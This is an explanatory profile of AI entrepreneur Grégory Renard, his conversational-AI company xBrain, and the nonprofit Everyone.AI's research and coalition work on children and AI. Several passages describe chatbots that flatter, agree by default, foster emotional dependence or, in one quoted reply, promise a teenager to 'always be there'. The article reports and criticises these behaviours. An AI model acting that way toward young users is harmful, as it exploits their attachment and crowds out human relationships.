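# Grégory Renard: from conversational AI to Everyone.AI

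## Training, companies and the move to Silicon Valley

Grégory Renard is a French artificial intelligence (AI) entrepreneur and the board president of Everyone.AI, a nonprofit that studies and teaches the opportunities and risks of AI for people aged 0 to 25. He previously worked on conversational AI, software that converses in ordinary language through speech or text. That work is relevant because children now talk to this kind of software.

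Most descriptions of Renard as an expert come from organisations close to Renard. Everyone.AI calls Renard an expert in its charity profile, Benevity's *everyone.AI INC*. Paris Peace Forum's *iRAISE (International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every child)* lists Renard among "renowned experts", alongside the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Forum, a French-based organisation that brings governments, companies and civil society together on international problems, leads the alliance jointly with Everyone.AI, so its list is not an independent judgement either.

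It is hard to find published sources that confirm Renard's education, any first companies in France, the date of his move to California, or any advisory and mentoring posts. The best-documented part of his career is a company called xBrain, but information on when it was founded and what later happened to it is missing.

### xBrain

On 6 February 2018 the trade site Call Centre Helper published an article that names Grégory Renard as co-founder and Chief AI Officer of xBrain. The article does not mention Everyone.AI, and the Benevity profile does not mention xBrain, so identifying him as the Renard of Everyone.AI is only a reasonable inference from the name and the field.

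The article is about a partnership between xBrain and Diabolocom, which supplies contact-centre software. It reads like a press release and quotes only executives of the two companies. xBrain made satisfaction.AI, a voicebot that answered telephone calls in place of a person, and had built a connector that let Diabolocom's customers use it at the start of incoming calls.

Laurent Pantanacce, xBrain's chief executive, explained how this would work. During opening hours, callers who did not want to queue could ask the machine instead. Human advisors had a version of the same software to help with their conversations, and they could take over when the machine had trouble with a call. Outside opening hours, the voicebot answered basic questions on its own. Frédéric Durand, Diabolocom's founder, credited xBrain with 20 years of research and development in language comprehension and voice interfaces.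 That would date the research, though not necessarily the company, to about 1998.

Renard said that clients' forecasts of demand were often out of date within weeks of the robot's launch, because they had underestimated how many people would call when the office was closed. Those callers, he added, were "ultimately very happy to interact with a robot" to check on a refund or an order.

Fortune (2024) reported less encouraging evidence from a YouGov survey, in which more than 80% of customers were willing to wait to talk to a real person, some for as long as 11 minutes. The survey and Renard's remark can both be right, because no person is available at eleven at night, and a caller who only wants the date of a refund may not care who supplies it. Still, Renard was selling the product, and the article gives no satisfaction scores to support the word "happy".

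Call Centre Helper reports that in some projects the technology supported 80,000 conversations a day and more than 1,000 at once. Both figures are plausible if the second is a peak, since 80,000 three-minute conversations spread evenly over a day would average only about 167 at once. The article says the voicebot could also relieve advisors of 30% of "unsolicited calls", and that customers had quadrupled one type of conversation on their shopping sites and multiplied the number of completed questionnaires by as much as 150. That last figure means little without a starting point, since a rise from 2 questionnaires to 300 would produce it. The article names no client for any of these results and gives no error rate, which a call-centre manager would presumably ask for first.

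xBrain and Diabolocom said they shared the belief that AI should increase people's cognitive and relational capacities, not replace them. Durand argued that the voicebot would spare advisors the repetitive requests that make the job exhausting and leave them the calls where their skill counts. These aims were in some tension with the companies' promise to absorb growing call volumes and extend opening hours "without additional resources", which in a call centre largely means without hiring. The same installation could do both, and which effect was greater would depend on what the client did with the time saved.

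### Cars, and a possible later company

xBrain seems to have worked on cars as well. Product Hunt's *Xbrain*, an undated listing that a user posted, describes a cloud-based AI platform for cars with over 40 voice-controlled applications, including phone calls, navigation, maintenance, calendar, news and eco-driving indicators. Renard's name is not on it, and neither is any carmaker's.

"Cloud-based" means that the processing ran on remote servers, which is awkward in a vehicle that can lose coverage. *Smart Voice Assistant* (2019), from the car-parts maker Continental, describes a hybrid assistant that ran partly in the cloud and partly on board, so that important driving functions did not depend on a connection. In a self-driving car, the command to stop would work even without a signal. The xBrain listing does not specify what happened when the signal dropped, though this would hardly matter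 for a calendar or a weather report.

*Gregory Renard*, a page on the financial data site Zonebourse, lists a person of that name as a director of Alygne, a company founded in 2019 in Redwood City, in Silicon Valley, to develop a platform for shopping and support services. This may well be a namesake, as the page has no biography and no start date for the directorship, although xBrain also worked in customer support, which suggests a connection.

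### How a voice assistant worked before large language models

*Showcase and Customer Service*, by the business-school academic Moysan, describes a bot as an autonomous program that provides a service and has something like a personality, with Apple's Siri as a well-known example. In this usage, a chatbot is a bot that works through a messaging platform such as WhatsApp. A voicebot like xBrain's does a similar job over the telephone.

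Call Centre Helper's article describes what the voicebot did for callers but not its internal design. Voice assistants of the period were similar in many ways, though, so Renard's caller with the missing refund can illustrate how a typical one worked. Suppose the caller asks where the refund is and adds that they returned the shoes two weeks ago.

The sound had to become text before anything else could happen. The software cut the recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measured the energy in each slice at different frequencies. An acoustic model scored how well those measurements fitted the sounds of possible words. A language model, tiny by today's standards, scored how likely the words were to occur together. In the classic formulation, the recogniser searched for the sequence of words W that made this product largest:

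P(A | W) × P(W)

Here A is the recorded sound, P(A | W) is the probability of that sound if the caller spoke the words W, and P(W) is the probability of anyone using those words. "Where's my refund" and "wears my refund" sound the same from many speakers, so only P(W) can separate them, because hardly anyone says the second phrase. Telephone calls made recognition harder because a traditional phone line cuts off most sound above about 3,400 hertz, where much of the difference between an "s" and an "f" lies.

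The next step was natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that analyses and produces human language. The software first had to identify the caller's *intent*, which here meant one item from a list of requests the developers had written. A shop's list might include refund status, order tracking, change of address and a few dozen more. The developers collected sample phrasings for each intent and trained a classifier on them to give every intent a probability. The sentence about the shoes might score 0.88 for refund status and 0.07 for starting a return. The software also had to extract the details of the request, known as *slots*. In this case they were the item (shoes) and the date of return, which meant converting "two weeks ago" into a calendar date.

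A component called the dialogue manager then applied rules to the result. Looking up a refund required an order number, which the caller had not given, so the dialogue manager would ask for it or search for an order under the caller's phone number. Once it had the order, the system queried the shop's records, put the amount and date into a prewritten sentence, and had a speech synthesiser read it out. If no intent scored above a set threshold, say 0.6, the system asked the caller to rephrase or passed the call to a person. The human advisors Pantanacce described would take over at this point.

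Errors add up in a chain like this. Suppose, to use invented but plausible figures, that the recogniser gets the words right in 95% of calls, the classifier gets the intent right in 90% of those, and the software gets the details right in 90% of what remains. Only about 77% of calls would get through all three steps without an error. A request that was missing from the list fared worse, since no correct intent existed for it. A caller who wanted the refund sent to a different card might well hear the date of the refund again. Fortune recalled that before ChatGPT, "chatbot" was a bit of a dirty word, and that to many consumers it meant a cheery program that struggled to understand what they were asking.

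Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can handle a request in almost any wording, keep track of what the caller said earlier and compose replies, so developers no longer need to foresee every question. They can also produce a convincing but false refund date, so a company still has to connect them to its records and restrict what they may do.

They also widened the range of conversation. A caller to a 2018 refund line could find out where the money was but could discuss little else, and had little reason to grow fond of the system. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound from patterns learned in data, can converse about nearly anything. The Paris Peace Forum's text on iRAISE warns that its capacity to mimic human relationships may lead children into unhealthy attachments.

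## The founding of Everyone.AI and its first report

Everyone.AI was studying the risk of such attachments by May 2024, when it published its first report, *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era* (2024), by Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty. This was eighteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The report's publication is the earliest firm date in the nonprofit's history, but the organisation must be somewhat older, because it already had a board president, an executive director and a chief learning officer.

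It is also unclear where the organisation began. Its registered name, everyone.AI INC, suggests an American corporation, and the report acknowledges support from the French consulate in San Francisco. However, the OECD's speaker biography *Mathilde Cerioli* lists the organisation under France. A group of French people working in California could explain both.

French Morning, a news site for French speakers in the United States, advertised a talk by the nonprofit's French co-founders and listed three speakers: Mathilde Cerioli, Anne-Sophie Seret and Céline Malvoisin. The OECD biography also calls Cerioli a co-founder, as did the host of a June 2026 panel at OpenAI. Renard is not on the list, and his documented title is board president. He may well have helped set up the organisation, but none of these sources credits him with it.

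### Who does what

Cerioli, the chief scientist, leads the research and appears in the report as Neugnot-Cerioli. She has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and a master's degree in psychology, according to Seton Hall Law's *Mathilde Cerioli*. French Morning reports that she also consults for educational technology and gaming companies. This work presumably shows her how such products are made, but it also ties her to industries that the report calls on governments to regulate.

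Seret, the executive director, came from sales and entrepreneurship and had worked with educational technology companies. WISE's *Anne-Sophie Seret* also lists her as chief program officer of the iRAISE alliance. Malvoisin, the chief learning officer, is a speech therapist who has treated children and adults with speech, language and neurological disorders. None of the three biographies mentions training in computer science, so Renard probably brings technical expertise that the others lack.

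The nonprofit advises regulators on rules for AI that involves children, helps companies adapt their products, and trains parents and educators to guide children's use of phones, social media, video games and generative AI. In the Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding child development in the AI era* (2025), Everyone.AI wrote that the first report had enabled it to create guidelines and interactive teaching materials. Advising both regulators and the companies they regulate can give an organisation influence with each, but it makes openness about funding more important.

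### Renard's contribution and public statements

The report's appendix lists Renard first among its AI and technology experts. His entry claims more than 20 years in natural language processing and "frugal AI", meaning AI that needs little computing power. It also mentions a 2022 award from a research programme linked to NASA and the SETI Institute, and says he helped initiate AI4Humanity, a French national AI initiative. It does not name xBrain, though two decades of language work would fit that career.

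Renard contributed to the report as an expert and reviewed the draft. He was a well-informed reviewer but not an independent one, because he chaired the board of the organisation that published it. The report does not attribute its forecasts to individual experts, so readers cannot tell which ideas came from him.

In one recommendation, Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty suggest that AI developers need professional ethics comparable to the Hippocratic Oath in medicine, and they cite an oath that Renard wrote with Jean and Dadian in 2018. They call it the "Humberton-Turing Oath" in the text and the Holberton-Turing Oath in the bibliography. They also note that nobody enforces such oaths yet.

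The oath is the closest thing in this material to a public statement by Renard, and it concerns AI developers rather than children. Neither the report nor his colleagues' biographies quote him on children or on why he joined Everyone.AI. The appendix lists him as a speaker at TEDx, Stanford and UC Berkeley but gives no topics or dates. The nonprofit's 2025 press release announcing its coalition, reposted by Financial Fortune Media, listed Renard among the experts and quoted Seret on behalf of the organisation.

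### How the report was made

Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty interviewed experts and reviewed published research on child development and technology. They give the number of experts as 15 in the summary and 16 in the description of the method, but the appendix names 14. They report that interviews averaged 105.4 minutes and totalled 14 hours and 3 minutes, which works out at eight interviews, perhaps because the experts spoke in pairs. These inconsistencies do not affect the argument much.

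Nine of the 14 experts worked in AI, technology or product development, and only five in child development. Everyone.AI has said that its child development specialists came from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Harvard. The appendix lists one professor among the five, at Pacific University in Oregon. The others worked at places such as Sesame Workshop and the online course company Udemy. Some may have had earlier ties to the universities Everyone.AI named.

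The report's argument begins with how experience shapes the brain. Young brains form many connections between nerve cells, prune those that get little use, and insulate nerve fibres so that signals travel more efficiently. Some abilities, such as vision, need experience that almost every child gets. If cataracts block a baby's sight for the first few months, vision problems can remain even after treatment. Other abilities, such as playing an instrument, depend on what each child does, and the authors expect AI to have most influence here. The brain also learns certain things more easily during *sensitive periods*. Learning a second language, for example, becomes much harder after about 17.

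A technology with no harmful content could therefore still harm a child by taking up time the child would otherwise have spent talking, playing or sleeping. Researchers call this displacement. Whether it is bad depends on what the technology displaces. An AI story that replaces half an hour of cartoons may be an improvement, while one that replaces a parent reading aloud probably isn't.

### Expected benefits and harms by age

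The report groups its findings by type of product (entertainment, education and conversational agents), so those about age are scattered. Arranged by age, they show that the balance of benefits and harms changes as children grow.

**Under three.** The authors expect the least benefit at this age. Infants and toddlers learn best from people who respond to them and seldom learn much from screens. A responsive machine might do somewhat better. In one experiment, two-year-olds copied a robot only if it had first made eye contact. The main danger is losing conversation and play with adults. One long-term study linked each extra daily hour of television at age two to a 7% drop in classroom engagement and a 6% drop in maths proficiency by fourth grade. Parents' own devices can also interrupt them and make them less responsive.

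Between three and six, children who cannot yet read can ask a talking machine questions, which gives them access to information they previously had to get from adults. Interactive characters in television programmes can also help them learn. But children of this age often misunderstand what they are talking to. Before the age of five, they may ask a voice assistant where they left their belongings, not realising that it doesn't have this information. Children aged three to six also copy humanoid robots' actions, even irrelevant ones, as they do with people.

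For children aged seven to eleven, immediate feedback and lessons adjusted to their level could help with schoolwork. The report warns that when programs rely on points and badges, children may start working for the rewards and lose interest in the subject. In one gamified course, students became less motivated over time and scored lower on the final exam than a class without the game elements. By 11, children understand privacy better than they did before seven but still struggle to apply the idea. Virtual reality can also confuse their memories. Some elementary school children who watched their avatar swim with orcas later believed they had done it themselves.

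In adolescence, the brain's reward system matures before the regions that control impulses, so teenagers take more risks when a reward is at stake. This makes them vulnerable to products designed to hold their attention. Online services can also connect them with supportive people, which matters especially to LGBTQ+ teenagers who cannot talk to their families. AI companions might reduce loneliness, or they might encourage dependence and take time away from friends.

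The report puts full brain maturity at around 25, an approximate age because the brain matures gradually. It proposes that governments adopt protections for people under 18.

### What researchers had measured with AI

Much of the evidence comes from older technology. The table separates the main kinds.

| Expected effect | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Short sight, poor sleep and inactivity | Studies of screens |
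| Less willingness to wait for rewards | Studies of smartphones and other mobile technology |
| Better learning from interactive programmes | Studies of children with conversational AI |
| Copying a machine's mistakes | Studies of children with robots |
| Emotional attachment | Studies of children with voice assistants and adults with companion chatbots |
| Weaker empathy and manners | Theory, plus anecdotes about children giving orders to assistants |

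The studies of screens are useful if AI keeps children in front of screens for longer. They apply less well to a talking speaker, which does not strain the eyes and lets a child run around the room, though it could still keep the child awake.

The studies in the other rows are closer to the subject, but most predate ChatGPT. Voice assistants in 2021 struggled to sustain a conversation, so experiments with them may understate both what children can learn from current systems and how attached children can become to them. Results from adults are also hard to apply to children. Some adults put a companion chatbot's supposed needs before their own, but ten-year-olds may do so more or less often.

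Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty acknowledge much of this. They describe their predictions as hypotheses and note that they did not choose the experts at random or conduct a systematic review. The report is therefore more useful for identifying what researchers should test than for estimating how many children AI will help or harm.

### Recommendations

The report recommends that governments rate the risk of AI products separately for children. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into levels from minimal to unacceptable risk, and a game character that poses little risk to an adult might deserve a higher risk rating for a six-year-old who thinks it is alive. The report also recommends having expert committees decide the ages at which children should use AI agents, extending guidelines on collecting minors' data from age 13 to 15, and testing the safety of digital products as strictly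 as that of physical ones. In the longer term, it proposes international cooperation modelled on the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC.

The report recommends that companies turn on parental controls by default, use the least addictive design possible, and judge educational products by what children learn instead of how long they use them. Companies that advertise benefits should prove them in randomised trials. For schools and parents, the report recommends AI literacy programmes and age guidelines like those for films.

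The demand for trials is hard to meet because, as the report acknowledges, technology changes faster than researchers can study it. A trial of a tutoring program might take a school year, and the company could replace the program's model before the trial ends. It might be more practical to test the teaching method thoroughly once, then run shorter checks after each major update.

The recommendations also conflict somewhat over who should be in charge. The one that cites Renard's oath favours empowering developers "rather than relying on regulators", while much of the rest of the list asks for regulation. An oath might help an engineer object to a harmful feature, but it gives a child's parents no remedy if the company releases the feature anyway.

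### The claim about attachment, and later evidence

A central claim of the report is that children are especially likely to treat AI as human, which can lead to strong emotional attachments. The World Economic Forum (2025) cited a study from the University of California, Irvine, which found that children aged three to six already believed smart devices had thoughts and feelings. This supports the claim that children treat AI as human, but the claim about attachment needs more evidence, because a child can believe that a smart speaker has feelings without being strongly attached to it.

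Cédric O, a former French digital minister, offers some evidence that children may be less drawn to artificial friends than the report warns, at least when they can play a game instead. He co-founded Mallow, which makes a screen-free speaker that plays interactive audio games with children aged four to ten. In the interview *Et si l’IA était enfin pensée pour les enfants ?*, he said that children find a personal tutor or a conversational agent tiresome.

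O was promoting a product, though, and his figures are inconclusive. Mallow developed its games with more than 300 children over about 6,000 sessions and nearly 1,000 hours, which averages about ten minutes per session and three hours per child. That is probably too little time for a deep attachment to form. Mallow evidently expects some children to call its system a best friend, because it designed the system to remind those who do that it is an imaginary character.

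The report also forecast that home assistants would resemble Aristotle, a voice assistant for young children that Mattel cancelled in 2017 after parents and experts objected. By November 2026, toys with generative AI were common enough that Naître et grandir asked two experts about the risks to development, communication, learning and privacy for *Jouets dotés d'IA* (2026), an article for parents.

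Parents may not know how much their children use this technology. Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty had argued that adults understand it less well than young people do, and Euronews' *Les enfants français utilisent bien plus l'IA* (2026) reported a survey in which French children used AI far more than their parents thought. In a US survey cited by Active for Life, 91% of parents who use AI said that it made them feel more confident, but a confident parent may still not know that their child confides in a chatbot.

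Daily YouTube use among children under two also rose from 24% to 35% in five years, according to Brookings' *Generation AI starts early*. Screens are likely to teach least at this age, according to the report, although the figures do not show how much of the viewing involved AI. More direct evidence remains scarce. In November 2026, two and a half years after Everyone.AI called for more research, Colombain's *Intelligence artificielle générative* (2026) covered a French report that still described generative AI's risks to children and adolescents as poorly understood.

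## The international coalition on AI and children since 2025

On 10 February 2025, nine months after its first report, Everyone.AI and the Paris Peace Forum announced the Beneficial AI for Children Coalition at the AI Action Summit, a gathering of governments and AI companies in Paris. According to the Forum's launch statement (Paris Peace Forum, 2025), the coalition would develop shared guidelines for AI products that children use, push for long-term research and promote AI literacy.

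Nine governments joined at the start: France, Denmark, Norway, Iceland, Bulgaria, Chile, Mexico, Senegal and Togo. Seven companies and 18 civil society organisations also joined at the start. The companies included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Hugging Face, and the civil society organisations included Common Sense Media, the British children's charity NSPCC and the digital rights group 5Rights. UNICEF and UNESCO worked closely with the coalition but were not listed as members.

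Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, later said in a recorded OpenAI panel, *Youth Wellbeing in the Age of AI* (2026), that France had used its diplomatic network to bring other countries into the discussion. That may explain why the list included both Iceland and Togo. The United States, home to most of the large AI companies, was not on it. A later biography of Cerioli from Seton Hall Law School gives the number of governments as 11.

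### What the members agreed to

The coalition's founding text, the Call to Action, has seven principles, including that AI products should suit a child's stage of development, collect as little personal data as possible, and come with explanations that children and their guardians can understand. It also sets five joint objectives, such as systematically assessing the benefits and risks of products and creating expert committees.

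The coalition's commitments are not binding. The version published by the Paris Peace Forum contains no deadlines, reporting duties or penalties, so a company could join without changing its products. This lack of obligations probably helped the coalition attract members quickly, but it makes membership weak evidence of how a company treats children.

The eight experts named in the Call to Action include Renard, Stuart Russell, Cerioli and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives at the London School of Economics. The text does not explain what the experts do, but the coalition's 2026 report on teenagers thanks Renard, as board president, among 21 people who contributed insights, feedback or discussion. A separate list of 17 experts consulted for the report includes Russell and Livingstone but not Renard, so he probably commented on the work as a member of the organisation.

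### A new name

iRAISE is the same coalition under a new name. The Forum's page for the original Call to Action now has iRAISE as its title, and Paris Peace Forum's *Recap of our Side Events at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes iRAISE as the initiative it launched with Everyone.AI a year earlier. The change probably came in 2025, because the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, a member that researches children's media, used the name when it listed a session at that October's Paris Peace Forum.

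### The report on teenagers

iRAISE released a report on teenagers and humanlike AI at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in early 2026. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, asks what AI owes people aged 13 to 18 when it can talk to them like a friend. "Anthropomorphic" refers to the human tendency to see feelings or intentions in things that have none.

Her team began by asking AI companies which decisions they found difficult. The companies wanted to know how human a chatbot's personality should seem, how often it should remind users that it is a machine, and whether to limit the length of conversations. They were also unsure when a chatbot should give a teenager a direct answer instead of helping them work it out, and how it should respond to suicidal thoughts.

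The experts she consulted thought most of these questions raised the same underlying issue of whether the chatbot remained a tool or began to replace other people. Friends disagree, take offence and get jealous, and teenagers learn from this how to repair a relationship or change their minds. A chatbot that is always available and nearly always agreeable gives them less practice at this.

In autumn 2025, companies, charities and researchers met for two days at the first iRAISE Lab, a workshop to turn these concerns into testable behaviours. In one exercise, small groups wrote two chatbot replies to a teenager who had argued with a jealous best friend. Both suggested a calm conversation and the same wording for it. In the second, the chatbot also claimed to have gone through jealousy in friendships at that age, promised to be there, and asked the teenager to report back so that they could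 plan the next message together. Participants consistently considered the more intimate style riskier, even when the advice was sound.

The comparison is useful but less controlled than Neugnot-Cerioli suggests. Only the cooler reply recommends talking to a trusted adult, so the replies differ in advice as well as tone. Some participants may have been reacting to the lack of that advice in the warmer reply.

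The Lab agreed on seven limits for users under 18. An AI system should not:

- take on a romantic or sexual role, even in role play;
- encourage emotional dependence or present itself as the only one who understands;
- leave any doubt that it is a machine;
- agree with the user by default;
- give bold advice when it knows little about the situation;
- respond to self-harm and similar disclosures without a clear route to human help;
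- discourage the user from ending the conversation.

Participants could not agree on how much empathy a chatbot should express, or whether "I want to help" wrongly implies that it has intentions. They also left open whether the limits should cover general-purpose chatbots or only products made for teenagers. The last question matters most in practice because many teenagers use the same chatbots as adults.

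Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that the Lab did not establish long-term effects. Participants wrote some of the replies while playing an AI system, so the examples may be more or less extreme than those from real products.

She also cites research published since the Lab was prepared. In a study by Kim, Xie and Yang, adolescents rated chatbots with a more personal style as more human, and those with weaker relationships and more anxiety were especially drawn to them. She describes such findings as independent support, but the study's lead author appears to be Pilyoung Kim, a psychologist who spoke at the Lab and contributed to the report. Kirk and colleagues, who did not contribute to the report, found that a more personal style increased signs of attachment in adults over four weeks.

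### Mapping the effects of generative AI

In New Delhi, the French minister Anne Le Hénanff also called for scientific contributions on AI and children, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). France held the presidency of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, and wanted evidence for its discussions. iRAISE responded with *Mapping of GenAI Impacts on Child Development*, which it launched in a webinar on 21 May 2026.

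Cerioli led the study and wrote it with Daniel Hipp of Children and Screens, a nonprofit in the coalition. The research group TLC Lab reports that Nandini Asavari Bharadwaj and Adam Dubé were scientific editors, and that Bharadwaj works part-time for Everyone.AI. None of the announcements credits Renard.

The authors reviewed research on four age groups and drew on specialists in child development, neuroscience, education and AI governance. Cerioli said 50 experts had endorsed the result. The subtitle calls it an "emerging scientific consensus", but endorsements are a poor measure of consensus because researchers who disagree have no reason to sign.

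Active for Life's *What parents should know about generative AI and child development* summarises the findings. The warnings about distracted parents, and about young children who think a talking character has a mind, match those in the first report. The summary adds that AI tools such as sleep trackers may help parents respond to a baby, and that the features that make AI useful for homework can also reduce the effort children aged six to twelve put into it. According to AFP's *Campaigners urge G7 chiefs to protect children from AI risks* (2026), the study again warned of emotional dependency among teenagers and of chatbots replacing their social contact.

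The study's general conclusion is that AI helps when it supports an ability the child is developing and harms when it does the work for the child. An experiment by Bastani and colleagues, cited in iRAISE's report on teenagers, is consistent with this. High-school students got better results in mathematics practice when they used an AI tutor. When the researchers took the tutor away, students who had used an ordinary chatbot interface did worse. A version that gave hints and had other safeguards largely avoided the problem. The experiment is stronger evidence than a survey, but it covered only mathematics and didn't measure effects on friendships.

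Most figures in the Paris Peace Forum's *Protecting Children in the Age of AI* (2026), the press release for the study, describe how many young people use AI. Among British users aged 13 to 18, the share using it weekly rose from 31.1% to 45.6% in a year. About 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used it for mental health advice. These numbers show why the subject is urgent, but they don't measure harm. Some of the young people who turned to AI for advice might otherwise have asked a parent, and others nobody.

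### Two events before the G7 summit

On 15 June 2026, shortly before the G7 leaders met in Evian, the Forum, Everyone.AI and the Human Technology Foundation presented the study in Paris. They also launched a manifesto by 95 young people from 19 countries, who wrote that neither AI companies nor adults who grew up without AI should decide alone on safeguards.

OpenAI held its own event on young people's wellbeing in Paris that day. Cerioli joined a panel with Chappaz, by then France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Cerioli said that surveys two years earlier had mostly covered cheating on homework, but that at least half of teenagers now occasionally used AI for companionship or more personal questions. She wanted regulators and companies to distinguish between children under 3, 6, 13 and 18, because a single category for everyone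 under 18 makes little developmental sense.

She also described how iRAISE had developed the Lab's work into an assessment tool. It rates 15 behaviours, which more than 20 experts helped identify. Some make the AI seem human, others concern its conversational style, such as making jokes, and the rest concern how it describes its relationship with the user. Experts then help set the point at which each behaviour becomes high-risk. The acceptable level depends on the situation. For example, a tutor should ask what a student did not understand, but the same persistence may be wrong with a child in distress.

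Cerioli gave the example of a chatbot replying to a teenager who had called it a best friend. The chatbot first explained that an AI cannot experience friendship as humans do, then said it enjoyed their conversations and would always be there. Lehane, who spoke next, listed OpenAI's five basic protections: age checks with a teenage version by default, parental controls, no targeted advertising, a way to escalate worrying conversations, and regular reminders that the user is talking to an AI. Cerioli's example suggests that such reminders achieve little if the chatbot then talks like a devoted friend.

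Lehane proposed an international institute for children's AI safety. Chappaz said that some regulation was necessary and wanted a children's mode by default, more data for researchers, and tests by companies before release.

The leaders' statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, supported parental controls and digital education. Neither idea was new, so it is hard to tell whether the mapping study influenced the wording.

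### A second coalition

A month later, on 10 July, France joined with Spain and Kenya to launch a similarly named coalition of 18 states (French Foreign Ministry, *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection*, 2026). Unlike iRAISE, it is led by states.

Governments launched the Children First Declaration at the Paris Peace Forum on 10 November 2026, and the United Arab Emirates joined it, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The same day, the French presidency published a charter for safer AI for children under the name of the state-led coalition. It is unclear whether Everyone.AI helped draft either text.

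### Should AI companies help write the guidelines?

The best argument for including companies is that they control the products. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Google makes Gemini, the two chatbots that US teenagers use most, according to a Pew survey cited by Neugnot-Cerioli. Product teams know which behaviours they can adjust and which questions come up in their work, so they are more likely to use guidelines that answer those questions. Neugnot-Cerioli gives roughly this reason for starting with the companies, saying it first empowered those who could make changes.

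However, starting with companies' questions can narrow the discussion. A product team will ask how warm a chatbot should be before it asks whether the company should offer it to 13-year-olds. Companies may also improve their reputations through work that commits them to nothing. Leanda Barrington-Leach, executive director of 5Rights, told AFP that companies rarely oppose safeguards for children openly because "it looks very bad for them". That would give even a reluctant company a reason to join.

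Companies don't appear to have controlled the report on teenagers. It opposes business models that depend on emotional reliance, and its limits on flattery and on keeping users talking could reduce the time people spend with a product. But the promised access has been incomplete. A year after the launch, Neugnot-Cerioli still described company data as difficult to obtain, which limited independent checks. The coalition also hadn't decided whether its limits should apply to general-purpose chatbots such as those its largest members sell.

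Information about funding is scarce. The report on teenagers has no funding statement, and a direct reply from Everyone.AI to concerns about its independence is hard to find. The clearest disclosed payment is for the other coalition, which is led by states. OpenAI announced in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* in November 2026 that it had signed the charter and would give $2 million to that coalition's research network. Under the charter, researchers control their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive results. The announcement mentions no money for Everyone.AI.

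Some members want more than voluntary guidelines. In July 2026 one of them, the 5Rights Foundation, coordinated a statement from over 100 organisations and experts, described in its *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children*. The laws 5Rights asked for would bind its corporate partners.

iRAISE could settle part of the argument by publishing its ratings of named products, including those of its members. When Cerioli read out the reply about friendship at OpenAI's event, she said she no longer knew which model had written it, and that they all did much the same.
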